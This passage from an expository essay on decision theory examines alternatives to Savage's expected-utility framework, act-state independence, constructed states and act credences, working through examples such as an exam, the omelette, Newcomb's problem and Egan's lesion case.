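Any probability for t greater than one half fits this ranking. If the programs can also include lotteries with known chances, and the agent has complete preferences over all programs, each program's expected utility becomes unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. The probabilities still need not be unique, as in the example of the two cooks with a coin.

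Blume and colleagues accept this loss because they want to represent how people actually describe their decisions. They discuss an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Only 18 per cent chose radiation when told how many patients survived, but 44 per cent did when told the equivalent number of deaths. The theory avoids contradictory acts, but if someone has not noticed that "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" mean the same thing, it can include a contradictory state in which one statement is true and the other false.

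### When the utilities are already known

The theory in Cassese's *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) requires two constant acts and certain splices, but not every act with finitely many consequences. Cassese knew of no other paper that avoided requiring all such acts, but the theories of Gaifman and Liu and of Blume and colleagues also avoid it.

Cassese begins with two numerical measures, one of how good each act is and one of how good each consequence is, and asks whether they are consistent with each other. A *psychological gamble* is a bet that people make with themselves about whether a result will live up to their expectations. Mathematically, it assigns a weight to each of finitely many acts, and its value is the weighted sum of their values. The two measures are *coherent* if any gamble that is at least as good as another in every state, as measured by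 the consequences, is also at least as good as measured by the acts.

In the kitchen, suppose the bowl is worth 90, and a bet that yields a cooked breakfast if the egg is rotten and toast if it is good is worth 10. The saucer's consequences are worth 95 if the egg is good and 75 if it is rotten. A weight of 0.95 on the bowl and 0.75 on the bet yields exactly the same amounts. Coherence therefore requires the saucer to be worth

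0.95 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 93.

Any other value would be incoherent. Cassese requires the weights in a gamble to sum to at most 1, but we can halve all the weights on both sides without changing the result. Here, weighted combinations of acts replace the additional acts used in Savage's proof.

Cassese proves that the measures are coherent exactly when the value of each act equals its expected utility plus a possible "bubble", a term that matters only for acts whose consequences have unbounded utility. The probability and the bubble are unique. But the theorem takes as given the utilities that Savage wanted to derive, so we can use it to recover the cook's beliefs only if we already know how much the cook values each breakfast.

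### Continuous and truncated acts

The economists Marcus Pivato and Vassili Vergopoulos restrict the domain to acts whose consequences vary continuously with the state. This restriction might suit a farmer whose harvest changes gradually with rainfall. It excludes most spliced acts, because the consequence usually jumps at the edge of the event. But constant acts are continuous, so restricting Savage's domain this way would not by itself exclude a constant act that yields "a good harvest in a wet year" even in dry years.

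*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) presents a 1989 theorem by Wakker that restricts only acts with infinitely many consequences. The set of acts must be closed under truncation, which means that replacing all of an act's consequences above some limit with the limit itself gives another act in the set. The consequences form a continuum, and the probability is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all consequences. The theorem helps with unbounded utilities but not with contradictory acts.

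### Which theories still include contradictory acts

In the table, "unique" utilities are unique except for their zero point and unit. The last column shows whether a theory requires contradictory acts when descriptions of consequences include what would have happened in other states, as with the hospital that has one kidney.

| Theory | Acts ranked | What replaces the missing acts | What is unique | Main price | Contradictory acts in the hospital's case? |
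|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | every function from states to consequences | nothing is missing | probability and utility | impossible acts | yes |
| Fishburn, 1970 | lotteries over the consequences possible in each state | two shared consequences and known chances | probability and utility | finitely many states; some probabilities assumed | yes |
| Gaifman and Liu, 2018 | a set closed under splicing, with two constant acts | bets that match a consequence on the event where it occurs | probability and utility | finite gambles; each consequence must have one value wherever it occurs | yes |
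| Gaifman and Liu, 2015 | the same | the same | probability, and a utility for each consequence on each event | value of a consequence varies with the event | yes |
| Fishburn, 1973–74 | pairs of an act and an event | mitigators | probability and utility | mitigators may not exist; comparisons are not choices | no |
| Luce and Krantz | acts that each cover some event | equally good acts on every event | probability and utility | such acts may not exist; some probabilities are hard to interpret | yes |
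| Blume and colleagues | any chosen set of programs | cancellation | neither | beliefs are not determined | no |
| Cassese | a set with two constant acts and certain splices | weighted combinations of acts | probability and bubble | utilities assumed | yes, if some act's value depends on the coin |

If the descriptions of consequences mention only the state in which they occur, such as "lemonade in hot weather", Savage's theory is the only one in the table that requires contradictory acts. The theories that use two constant acts require two consequences that could occur in any state, but most consequences can be restricted to the states their descriptions mention.

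The hospital's case is harder because the hospital cannot freely splice its consistent acts. Gaifman and Liu's theories allow the fair toss on heads to be spliced with a reference consequence on tails. In the resulting act, Ann wins a fair toss that Bob could not have won. Luce and Krantz's theory has the same problem, since it allows restricted acts to be combined in the same way.

Fishburn's theory of 1973–74 avoids the contradiction but cannot represent the hospital's preference for a fair toss. Its domain includes a lottery that gives Ann and Bob equal chances of getting the kidney. The lottery's value in the theory is the average of the values of giving the kidney outright to Ann and to Bob, so the lottery cannot rank above both. If the lottery is as fair as the toss, the hospital should prefer it to both.

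Blume and colleagues can represent the hospital's preference if they treat tossing the coin as a primitive choice and leave the troublesome splices out of the set of choices. But the hospital's ranking of its three actual options is then consistent with any probability of heads.

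## States that do not depend on what the agent does

In Savage's theory, which state obtains must not depend on which act the agent chooses, a condition called *act–state independence*. For example, breaking an egg does not make it rotten, and buying lemonade does not warm the weather. But people often act to influence the thing they are unsure about, and the theory covers these decisions only if we can describe them with states that satisfy the condition.

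### An exam

A student can either study for an exam or relax. Suppose the states are "pass" and "fail", and her utilities are as follows.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 8 | 0 |
| **Relax** | 10 | 2 |

Relaxing is better by 2 in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who concludes that studying is wasted effort, because it is wasted if he will pass and also wasted if he will fail. He overlooks the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. Suppose our student has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.2 chance if she relaxes. Then

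- study: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2
- relax: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

and she should study.

This calculation uses a different probability of passing for each act, while Savage's theorem gives each state a single probability for all acts. If "pass" has probability p, relaxing is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) = 8p + 2 and studying is worth 8p. Relaxing is worth 2 more than studying whatever p is, so a student who sensibly prefers to study violates Savage's postulates.

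P2 and P3 lead to this conclusion through a spliced act, which has the same consequence as relaxing if she passes and the same consequence as studying if she fails. She should prefer relaxing to the spliced act, because they differ only if she fails, and the spliced act to studying, because they differ only if she passes. But to perform the spliced act, she would have to choose how to prepare based on whether she passes, which depends on how she prepares.

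The theory does even worse if she doesn't mind studying. Then the only consequences are "pass" and "fail", and both studying and relaxing lead to "pass" in the first state and "fail" in the second. Savage identifies an act with its consequences in each state, so he would have to count studying and relaxing as the same act.

### States built from acts

The usual remedy is to choose different states. *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory* (Machina, 2003) gives the example of a homeowner deciding whether to install a lightning rod. The rod changes the chance that the house will burn down, so Machina treats the fire as part of the consequences. His states are a big lightning strike, a small one and none. A big strike burns the house down with or without the rod, and a small one burns it down only if there is no rod.

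Suitable states can be hard to find. How long a smoker lives depends on whether she quits, so her lifespan cannot serve as a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Savage would need states that describe how her body tends to react to smoking. In the exam example, the states would need to describe what the student has already learned and which questions will come up.

One can also construct the states mechanically, by letting each state specify what would result from each act. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, finds this method in Fishburn's 1970 book, in later work by Schmeidler and Wakker, and in his own work with Schmeidler. Schipper also finds it in the work of Allan Gibbard and William Harper, with an attribution to Jeffrey. Applied to the exam, the method gives four states.

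| | Pass either way | Pass only if she studies | Fail either way | Pass only if she relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Study** | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Relax** | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The last state would obtain if studying would leave her too tired to think, which she considers impossible. We can now use the same probabilities for both acts:

- study: 0.2 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 7.2
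- relax: 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0 × 10 = 3.6

Relaxing is no longer better in every state, so she can prefer to study without violating Savage's postulates. Machina's three kinds of lightning correspond to the first three of these states. He leaves out the fourth possibility, that the house would burn down only if it had a rod.

#### What the student cannot find out

The student's chances of passing, 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she relaxes, do not determine the probabilities of the four states. She could give "pass only if she relaxes" a probability of 0.05, "pass either way" 0.15, "pass only if she studies" 0.75 and "fail either way" 0.05, and neither the two chances nor the expected utilities would change. Records of past students might confirm the two chances, but they could not determine the four probabilities, because no student both studied and relaxed for the same exam.

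Savage would try to settle the matter by offering her bets on the individual states. This is difficult, Karni explains, because a patient who has surgery at one hospital cannot find out how the same operation would have gone at another, so we can never fully observe a state that describes both. Suppose the student bets on "pass only if she studies". If she studies and fails, or relaxes and passes, she has lost the bet. But no result could show that she has won, because if she studies and passes, she might have passed anyway, and if she relaxes and fails, she might have failed anyway.

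The theorem therefore requires her to have an exact probability for something that neither evidence nor a settled bet could reveal. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that it can be irrational to pick a probability arbitrarily and then act as if one had good reason for it. They find Savage's postulates more convincing for states that arise naturally in a problem than for states that a theorist has constructed. In this example, the arbitrary part of the probability doesn't affect whether she should study, but it does change how she ranks other functions in Savage's domain, such as a bet on whether her choice affects her result. The probability of winning that bet could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9.

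### Gibbard's two conditions

Gibbard worked out what states must be like for Savage's theorem to measure how effectively an act would promote what the agent wants. Joyce's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* presents these requirements as two conditions.

- **Definiteness of Outcome:** given any state, the agent is certain what each act would lead to, in every respect she cares about.
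- **Instrumental Act Independence:** the agent is certain that each state would obtain if she performed a given act exactly when it does in fact obtain.

The states "pass" and "fail" satisfy neither condition. Even given that she will pass, the student can't be certain that she would pass if she relaxed. States that describe only which questions the examiner has set satisfy the second condition but not the first, since her result also depends on how well she answers. The four constructed states satisfy both, provided there is a fact about what would result from each act.

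There may be no fact about what would happen if an agent acted in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it may be neither true nor false that a coin would land heads if someone tossed it. Similarly, if the student relaxed, she might have to guess some of the answers, and there may be no fact about whether she would guess correctly.

Brian Skyrms avoids this problem by letting the states describe only what the agent cannot influence. He works out the expected utility of each act given each state and then averages over the states. Suppose the exam is equally likely to be easy or hard. On an easy exam, the student is certain to pass if she studies and has a 0.3 chance if she relaxes. On a hard exam, her chance is 0.8 if she studies and 0.1 if she relaxes.

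| | Easy exam | Hard exam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| **Relax** | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

This gives the same answer without saying what would have happened if the student had prepared differently. But an act can now have more than one consequence in a single state, so it is no longer a function from states to consequences, as Savage's theorem requires. Acts would be functions again if we treated the chances themselves as consequences. But the Rectangular Field Assumption would then require us to include an act that makes a student who studies certain to pass a hard exam, even though a "hard" exam is defined as one that she has only a 0.8 chance of passing if she studies.

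### Sixteen acts and 65,536 states

The four constructed states also conflict with the Rectangular Field Assumption. Suppose, for simplicity, that the student cares only about whether she passes. There are then 2⁴ = 16 functions from the four states to the two results, including studying and relaxing, and the assumption implies that all 16 are acts. But as in Schipper's example of the firm, only four are coherent, because a coherent act has to yield a pass in "pass either way" and a failure in "fail either way".

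But we built the states by listing what would result from each act. With 16 acts and two possible results, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states. The number of functions from these states to the two results has 19,729 digits. If we count those functions as acts too, we have to build the states again, and so on without end.

Starting with more acts would not help. With at least two results, there are always more functions from states to results than there are states, and more ways to assign results to acts than there are acts, even if the sets are infinite. So if the states include every way of assigning results to the acts, the acts cannot include every function from states to results.

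Even the first round produces many more acts than anyone could choose. Gilboa and colleagues (2009) say that the acts we can conceive of outnumber the available ones by "two orders of magnitude". Each order here is an exponential step, so two acts lead to four states, and four states lead to 16 functions. Ten acts would lead to 1,024 states and a 309-digit number of functions.

The 16 functions in the exam example form 120 pairs, and only one is the choice between studying and relaxing. Schipper thinks people can face more of these choices than some critics allow, and he counts the six pairs that the four coherent acts form. But the student could perform the two coherent acts other than studying and relaxing only with help from someone who knew which way of preparing would work.

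### Where the growth could stop

Karni builds the states only from what he calls *basic actions*, which are courses of action that someone can carry out and whose results independent observers can agree on. The person who acts need not be the one who decides. For example, running a horse race is a basic action of the organisers. Karni fixes the states before defining the set of acts that the agent ranks. A bet on the race adds no states because it isn't a basic action.

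For bets, there is a good reason to stop expanding the set of states after one round. A bet pays according to the state, so anyone who knows the state and the terms of the bet knows what it will pay. Similarly, each of the student's original four states determines what all 16 functions yield. Only four of the 65,536 new states are consistent with how we defined those functions. In the others, at least one function does not yield what its definition specifies, as if a bookmaker had refused to pay. If the student worries about that, she can treat placing the bet as a basic action and include the bookmaker's honesty in the states.

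This reasoning does not make sense of the contradictory functions. One of the 16 functions assigns a pass to the state "fail either way", and no bet could produce that result. She might pass by bribing the examiner, but bribery would then be a third basic action, which would enlarge the set of states and bring the contradiction back, as happened with Schipper's stranger offering $100. Karni's rule gives us a principled way to specify the states, but not a reason to rank every function from them to the results.

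When Karni applies the method to Savage's omelette, he finds five consequences, one fewer than Savage. Someone who throws the sixth egg away without inspecting it sees only a five-egg omelette and cannot tell whether a good egg was wasted, so Karni counts the two cases as one consequence. Breaking the egg into the bowl and breaking it into the saucer still have two possible results each, so there are four states. In two of them, the egg would seem good in one container and rotten in the other. If the cook is certain that both inspections are reliable, we can ignore these two states, and the other two are Savage's "good" and "rotten". Otherwise, all four states remain, and there are 5⁴ = 625 functions from states to consequences. Only 81 of these assign to every state a consequence that one of the cook's three actions would produce in that state.

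#### Contingencies

Gilboa and colleagues proposed coarser contingencies in their 2020 paper. These stop the growth because they need not resolve all uncertainty, so we can offer the agent a new act without adding its results to every contingency. *States and Eventualities*, an earlier version of the paper, treats a state as an "eventuality" that theorists implicitly assume is independent of how they observe the agent's preferences.

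The exam shows why that independence matters. If we offer the student $100 for passing, she may study harder, which would change the chance we want to measure. A bet on which question is in a sealed exam paper avoids this problem, and we can settle the bet by opening the paper. But the question alone doesn't determine whether she will pass, so studying and relaxing are not functions from such contingencies to "pass" and "fail".

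Contingencies therefore stop the growth for a good reason, but they may leave out what the agent most needs to know. Gilboa and colleagues say that contingencies and states coincide when the situation is simple enough. Savage's bet on the brown and white eggs seems to be such a case, since opening the eggs settles everything that matters to the bet.

#### Removing states or acts

Schipper considers three other responses, none of which satisfies him. The first keeps only the states in which every result would follow from some act. For the exam, this removes "pass either way" and "fail either way", and all the remaining functions are coherent. But it can lead to bad advice. A better-prepared student with the original utilities might give "pass either way" a probability of 0.9 and "pass only if she studies" and "fail either way" 0.05 each. Relaxing then has an expected utility of 9.2 and studying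 7.6. If we remove the states in which her effort makes no difference, studying has an expected utility of 8 and relaxing only 2.

The second response keeps all the states but only the coherent acts. If she cares only about her result, every coherent act yields a pass in "pass either way", so that state is null by Savage's definition, however likely she thinks it is. This does not affect the choices of someone who maximises expected utility, but Schipper shows that it can affect those of a more cautious person. In his example, two options both lose $36 in one of three states. The person considers two sets of probabilities and judges each option by the lower of its two expected values. The first option is better, by 24 to 20, when all three states are included, but the second is better, by 48 to 44, when the state in which both lose $36 is left out.

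The third response is to accept the contradictory acts. Savage told Aumann he could imagine the lady in Aumann's example dying medically and yet being restored in good health to her husband. Schipper adds that people sign contradictory contracts, which is one reason contracts end up in court. But someone who signs such a contract will get whatever the court decides, so her choice doesn't show how she would rank two incompatible results occurring together, though it may show what she expects a judge to do.

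### The charge of circularity

The Stanford Encyclopedia also objects that the search for independent states is circular. Savage wants to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences, but P2 is reasonable only if the agent thinks the states are independent of its acts. So before we can use the theory to discover the agent's beliefs, we already have to know some of them, namely which states it considers independent.

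Suppose an observer describes the student's decision with the states "pass" and "fail" and then sees her choose to study. She may think that studying will help her pass, she may enjoy studying more than the observer realises, or she may be irrational. Her choice does not show which explanation is right, and the observer cannot use Savage's theorem to find out, because the theorem assumes that the states do not depend on what she does.

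Building the states from the acts answers part of the objection. The observer can list all four states without knowing whether the student thinks her effort matters. If she thinks it makes no difference, she can assign probability zero to the two states in which it does.

The observer still has to know which acts and results the student has in mind. Karni stresses that it is up to the cook whether the two ways of inspecting the egg could disagree, while in Savage's version the observer decides. The observer also has to know whether the student regards her choice as evidence of which state obtains. For instance, she might believe that most students who study would pass even if they didn't. Choosing to study would then be evidence that she is that kind of student, even though it would not cause her to be one.

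Gibbard's conditions openly restrict the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences. Joyce approves of this because he rejects the attempt to reduce the rules of rational belief to rules about desire. He objects that basing a theory on Savage's theorem also brings in constant acts and the problem of small worlds. The circularity does little harm to Savage's main purpose of checking his own decisions for consistency, since he could ask himself whether he thought the states were independent of his acts. But it is a serious problem for an observer trying to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices alone.

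## When the agent's own choice is among the uncertain facts

The student deciding whether to study for her exam can be uncertain about what she will do as well as about the exam, because she is part of the world she reasons about. She might remember that she relaxed before every earlier exam and conclude that she probably will again. Such beliefs can be useful. A revision timetable is pointless if she won't follow it, and how well a tutor has prepared may depend on whether the tutor expects her to study.

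Savage's theory cannot represent this belief. His probabilities apply only to events, which are sets of states, and every state has to be compatible with every act, so no event amounts to "I will study". Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, points out that the same is true of anything that depends partly on what the agent does, such as whether it will eat dinner tomorrow. An agent could therefore satisfy all of Savage's postulates and still have incoherent beliefs about its own acts.

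### Adding the choice to the states

One could try to solve this by including the agent's choice in the states. If the cook is choosing only between the bowl and the saucer, there are now four states.

| | Good egg, cook uses bowl | Good egg, cook uses saucer | Rotten egg, cook uses bowl | Rotten egg, cook uses saucer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bowl** | six-egg omelette | ? | no omelette | ? |
| **Saucer** | ? | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | ? | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |

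Savage's theory needs a consequence in every cell. For the bowl in the second column, we could enter a six-egg omelette with nothing to wash, since that is what using the bowl would have produced. But in that state the cook uses the saucer, so there is a saucer to wash. We could instead enter what actually happens in that state, a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash. But if we fill all the gaps this way, the two rows become identical, and Savage would count them as the same act.

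Previously, the acts the cook could perform were consistent, and the Rectangular Field Assumption added the contradictory ones. Now even using the bowl is a contradictory act. Of the 4⁴ = 256 functions from the four states to the four consequences, only one is consistent. It assigns to each state the consequence of what the cook does in that state, so the cook could not choose it or turn it down.

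These states also violate act–state independence as badly as possible, because the cook's choice determines which of them can obtain. If we left the problematic cells empty and defined each act only on the states in which the cook chooses it, much as Luce and Krantz define acts on different events, the bowl and the saucer would have no states in common, so we could not use P2 to compare them. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, also objects that Luce and Krantz's theory has agents assign probabilities to their own acts, which he thinks no decision theory should do.

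### More acts than states

Even if we accept the contradictory cells and treat each row as a list of hypothetical results, there are too few states for the agent to choose each ranked act in at least one state. The agent chooses at most one act in each state, so this would require at least as many states as acts. But under the Rectangular Field Assumption, n states and m consequences give mⁿ acts, which is more than n if m is at least 2. With four states and 256 acts, there are at least 252 acts that the cook does not choose in any state.

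Georg Cantor's diagonal argument proves the same thing for infinite sets. Let r(s) be the consequence that the agent actually gets in state s, given the act it chooses there. Take any two consequences x and y, and define an act d as follows:

d(s) = y if r(s) = x, and d(s) = x otherwise.

The function d assigns one consequence to each state, so it is an act under the Rectangular Field Assumption. Suppose the agent chooses d in some state t. It then gets d(t), so r(t) = d(t). But we defined d so that d(s) differs from r(s) in every state s. So the agent does not choose d in any state.

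Savage could reply that an agent can rank an act without thinking it might ever choose that act, just as a shopper can rank a yacht without expecting to buy one. This reply is fair, but it conflicts with Savage's view that decisions could in principle reveal any preference. If the states describe every offer the agent might receive and every choice it might make, then his domain always includes acts that the agent is certain it will never choose.

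The counting argument can fail if the theory includes only measurable acts. Suppose there are finitely many consequences and the states are infinite sequences of coin tosses. The acts that depend on only finitely many tosses can be listed as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Let the agent choose f₁ if the first heads comes on the first toss, f₂ if it comes on the second, and so on. The agent then chooses each of these acts in some state, and "I choose f₂" is an event with a probability. The act d isn't on the list because it depends on infinitely many tosses. Savage's proof requires a larger collection of events, which allows more acts. There are still enough states for the agent to choose each act in some state, but there are too many acts for each to have a positive probability. The contradictory cells remain, however, because f₁ must still have a consequence in the states where the agent chooses f₂.

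### Newcomb's problem

Leaving the agent's choice out of the states matters most when somebody else has predicted that choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

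| | She expected one box | She expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in them. But suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Those who take one box then get an average of

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

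and those who take both get

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

*Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of each state given the act, so it recommends taking one box. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the act would cause, so it recommends taking both. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They add that someone who expects to face it could sensibly train themselves to take one box, though taking both would still be the rational choice when the time came.

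If the states are the two predictions, Savage's theory recommends taking both boxes, because it uses the same probabilities for both choices. But the Encyclopedia also describes the problem using the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, while taking both yields $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. If the prediction has a 0.99 probability of being right, Savage's formula gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the theory now recommends taking one box.

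The two pairs of states are independent of the agent's choice in different senses. The choice is evidence of what the predictor expected but cannot affect it. Whether she was right depends causally on the choice, but the choice is no evidence of it, since she is equally reliable whichever option the agent takes. Savage's formula alone does not determine which pair to use. Gibbard's condition allows only the first pair, because it requires causal independence.

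The first pair of states also brings in the agent's beliefs about its own choice. Let q be the probability that the predictor expected one box, and p the agent's *act credence* for taking one box, which is its own probability that it will do so. If the agent accepts that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time either way, then

q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), and so p = (q − 0.01) / 0.98.

An agent with a q of 0.206, for example, must have an act credence of 0.2. Savage's theory requires a value for q, so this agent is committed to an act credence even though the theory has no place for one.

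Ellery Eells argued that enough self-knowledge would end the conflict between the two decision theories. Suppose the predictor relied on the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows what these are. The agent then learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes. But according to the Encyclopedia, critics object that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or how these lead to their choices.

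### The case against act credences

Savage's omission of act credences would be a merit if a deliberating agent could not, or should not, have them. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this view in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* The weaker version is that an agent cannot be certain, while deliberating, that it will or will not choose a particular option. The stronger version, which Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi defend, is that it cannot assign any probabilities to its options at all.

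Spohn's main argument is that act credences play no role in choice. An agent chooses the act it likes best. How much it likes an act depends on what it thinks would result and how much it would like those results, not on how likely it thinks it is to choose the act. Spohn adds that a decision theory should include only beliefs and desires that show up in choices and preferences, so it should leave act credences out.

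He also argues from betting. If an agent has a probability for something, it should be willing to bet on it at suitable odds. But an agent can guarantee that it wins a bet on its own act, so only the size of the gain matters. In Rabinowicz's example, the gain must exceed 4 to make an otherwise inferior act the best. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 is worth taking, because the agent can perform the act and gain 5. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but is not worth taking, because it adds only 2. So no particular odds mark the limit of what the agent would accept.

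Levi's argument, which he restates in Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses four premises:

1. An act is an option for an agent only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility that it will perform the act.
2. If an agent uses probabilities to calculate expected utility, they are also its fair betting rates.
3. An agent who is offered a bet on its own act controls both the act and the bet.
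4. Principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an act that the agent could choose.

Suppose we offer the first cook, who values the saucer at 93 and the bowl at 90, a bet that pays 10 if the cook uses the saucer. If the bet costs 9, using the saucer and taking the bet is worth 94, compared with 93 for the saucer without the bet, 90 for the bowl without it, and 81 for the bowl with it. Using the saucer and taking the bet is best at any price below 10. So the cook's fair betting rate for the saucer is 1, and Levi concludes that the cook must be certain of using it. But then using the bowl is not a serious possibility, so it is not an option. The same reasoning applies to any inferior act, so an agent with act credences would never have an irrational option for principles of choice to rule out.

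Levi allows that an agent could coherently have act credences, but it could not use them to calculate expected utilities without making the principles of choice empty, and he thinks they would have no other use in deliberation. He regards Savage's division between acts, states and consequences as a rule about which propositions get probabilities in a given decision. The same proposition can be an act in one decision and a state in another. So the student can predict today whether she will follow her timetable next week, as long as she is not deciding about it today.

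For the same reason, Levi denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to mean that, given her prediction, the agent will probably do what she predicted. To work out the probability of a prediction given the agent's choice, we also need the prior probability of each prediction, and that commits the agent to an act credence. The prior can matter a great deal. If 99 per cent of predictions of each kind are correct but only one in a thousand is a prediction of one box, someone who takes one box has only about a 9 per cent chance of finding the million.

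### Bets on one's own acts

Rabinowicz objects that Levi's cook is willing to *use the saucer and take the bet*, which is not the same as being willing to take the bet. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if they might not swerve. Similarly, a cook who might use the bowl out of habit should not pay 9.99 for a bet that pays 10 if the cook uses the saucer. Levi replies that this cook is not in full control of its act, so it isn't choosing between the bowl and the saucer.

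Rabinowicz also finds that Spohn's betting argument tacitly assumes the agent is sure it will perform the act once it has taken the bet. Otherwise, the gain is not all that matters. An agent certain of its own rationality could be sure of this, but it could then also work out which options it will not choose, which even the weaker view rules out.

He thinks the argument can do without this assumption. Offering an agent a bet on an act gives it a new reason to perform the act, which changes how likely it is to do so. The bet therefore cannot measure how likely the agent thought the act was beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. Rabinowicz accepts that agents have no betting rates for their current options, but he concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates, rather than that agents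 have no credences about their acts.

This seems the better conclusion, because the same reasoning would otherwise rule out too many probabilities. A bet on whether the student will study next week also gives her a reason to study, yet Levi agrees that she can have a probability for that. One could measure that probability by offering her a bet she will forget as soon as she makes it. This method fails if she is choosing whether to study now, because she has no time to forget the bet before she chooses.

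Rabinowicz describes one kind of bet that could, in principle, measure an act credence. The agent agrees to a stake and a price before learning whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it, and has no idea which is more likely. Suppose it judges the agreement by the worse of the two expected results. If its act credence is 0.3 and the stake is 10, it will agree to a price of 3, because buying and selling are then both worth 0. It will refuse a price of 4, because buying would then be worth −1. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about whether they will buy or sell. An agent that generally chooses by the worst case also violates Savage's postulates.

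So even if Rabinowicz is right that agents have act credences, Savage cannot accept them as easily, because he defines probability by preferences among bets and cannot weaken the connection between the two.

### What act credences might be for

Rabinowicz gives three answers to Spohn's claim that act credences have no role in decisions. They do no harm, so it is unclear why an agent should discard a well-supported prediction about itself when it starts to deliberate. They could also save effort, since an agent need not think long about an unattractive option that it will probably not choose. And they can help explain why some decisions are unstable. Elliott adds that agents might have act credences even if these had no role in decisions. People prefer some events to others, for example, although preferences about which event occurs have no role in an agent's choices in Savage's theory.

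Joyce (2009) analyses an unstable decision in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, using an example from Andy Egan. You have a gun aimed at King Alfred, whose death would begin a golden age. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss, and Alfred tortures anyone who misses. The lesion also gives people the nerve to shoot, so 70 per cent of people with it shoot in this situation, compared with only 10 per cent of people without it.

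| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| **Shoot** | −10 | 10 |
| **Refrain** | 0 | 0 |

You cannot affect whether you have the lesion, so Savage could use having it and not having it as the states. With a probability of 0.3 for the lesion, shooting is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4, and you should shoot. But 75 per cent of the people who shoot have the lesion, so if you become certain that you will shoot, shooting is worth only −5 and you have a reason to refrain. Only 12.5 per cent of those who refrain have it, so if you become certain that you will refrain, shooting is worth 7.5 and you have a reason to shoot.

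Joyce argues that you should not act on the initial figure of 4, because it ignores the evidence that you are now inclined to shoot. You should keep adjusting your beliefs until your inclinations no longer change them, which happens when the probability of the lesion reaches 0.5 and both acts are worth 0. If you keep fixed the probability of the lesion given each act, your credence that you will shoot is then 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. If you instead keep fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, it is 0.4, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. Joyce prefers the second approach but has no decisive argument for it. Either way, he thinks you may then rationally shoot or refrain, whereas Egan thinks you should refrain.

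One can reject Joyce's verdict and still accept that act credences matter here, since your beliefs about what you will do affect your estimate of what shooting would achieve. Spohn could avoid this conclusion only by denying that you have any probability for having the lesion, because he holds that a deliberating agent has no unconditional probabilities for events that its acts are evidence about. That denial is hard to accept, because you either already have the lesion or don't, and doctors know how common it is in the population.

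*Deliberation welcomes prediction* (Hájek 2016) gives a broader defence of act credences, answering arguments about agency, empty principles of choice, betting and decision theory, and suggesting many further uses for them. But some of the disagreement may be verbal. Joyce holds that free agents need not match their beliefs about their own acts to the evidence they had beforehand, because deciding to do something itself supports the belief that they will do it. Liu and Price argue that this is effectively Levi's view in other words. Their argument is roughly that when a deliberating agent asks herself what she will do, she answers by deciding, and it makes little difference whether we call the answer a prediction or an intention.

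Vavova describes the view that Hájek attacks as one about evidence: it is not rational, while deliberating, to take into account predictions of what you are likely to do. Joyce partly agrees about how an agent should form beliefs about its own act. But in his treatment of the lesion, the agent must use those beliefs to estimate the probability that it has the lesion, so at least this part of the disagreement is substantive.

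### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses two requirements to judge whether a theory treats the agent as part of the world. *Richness* requires the theory to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about the agent itself. *Austerity* requires the theory to include only what the agent considers possible.

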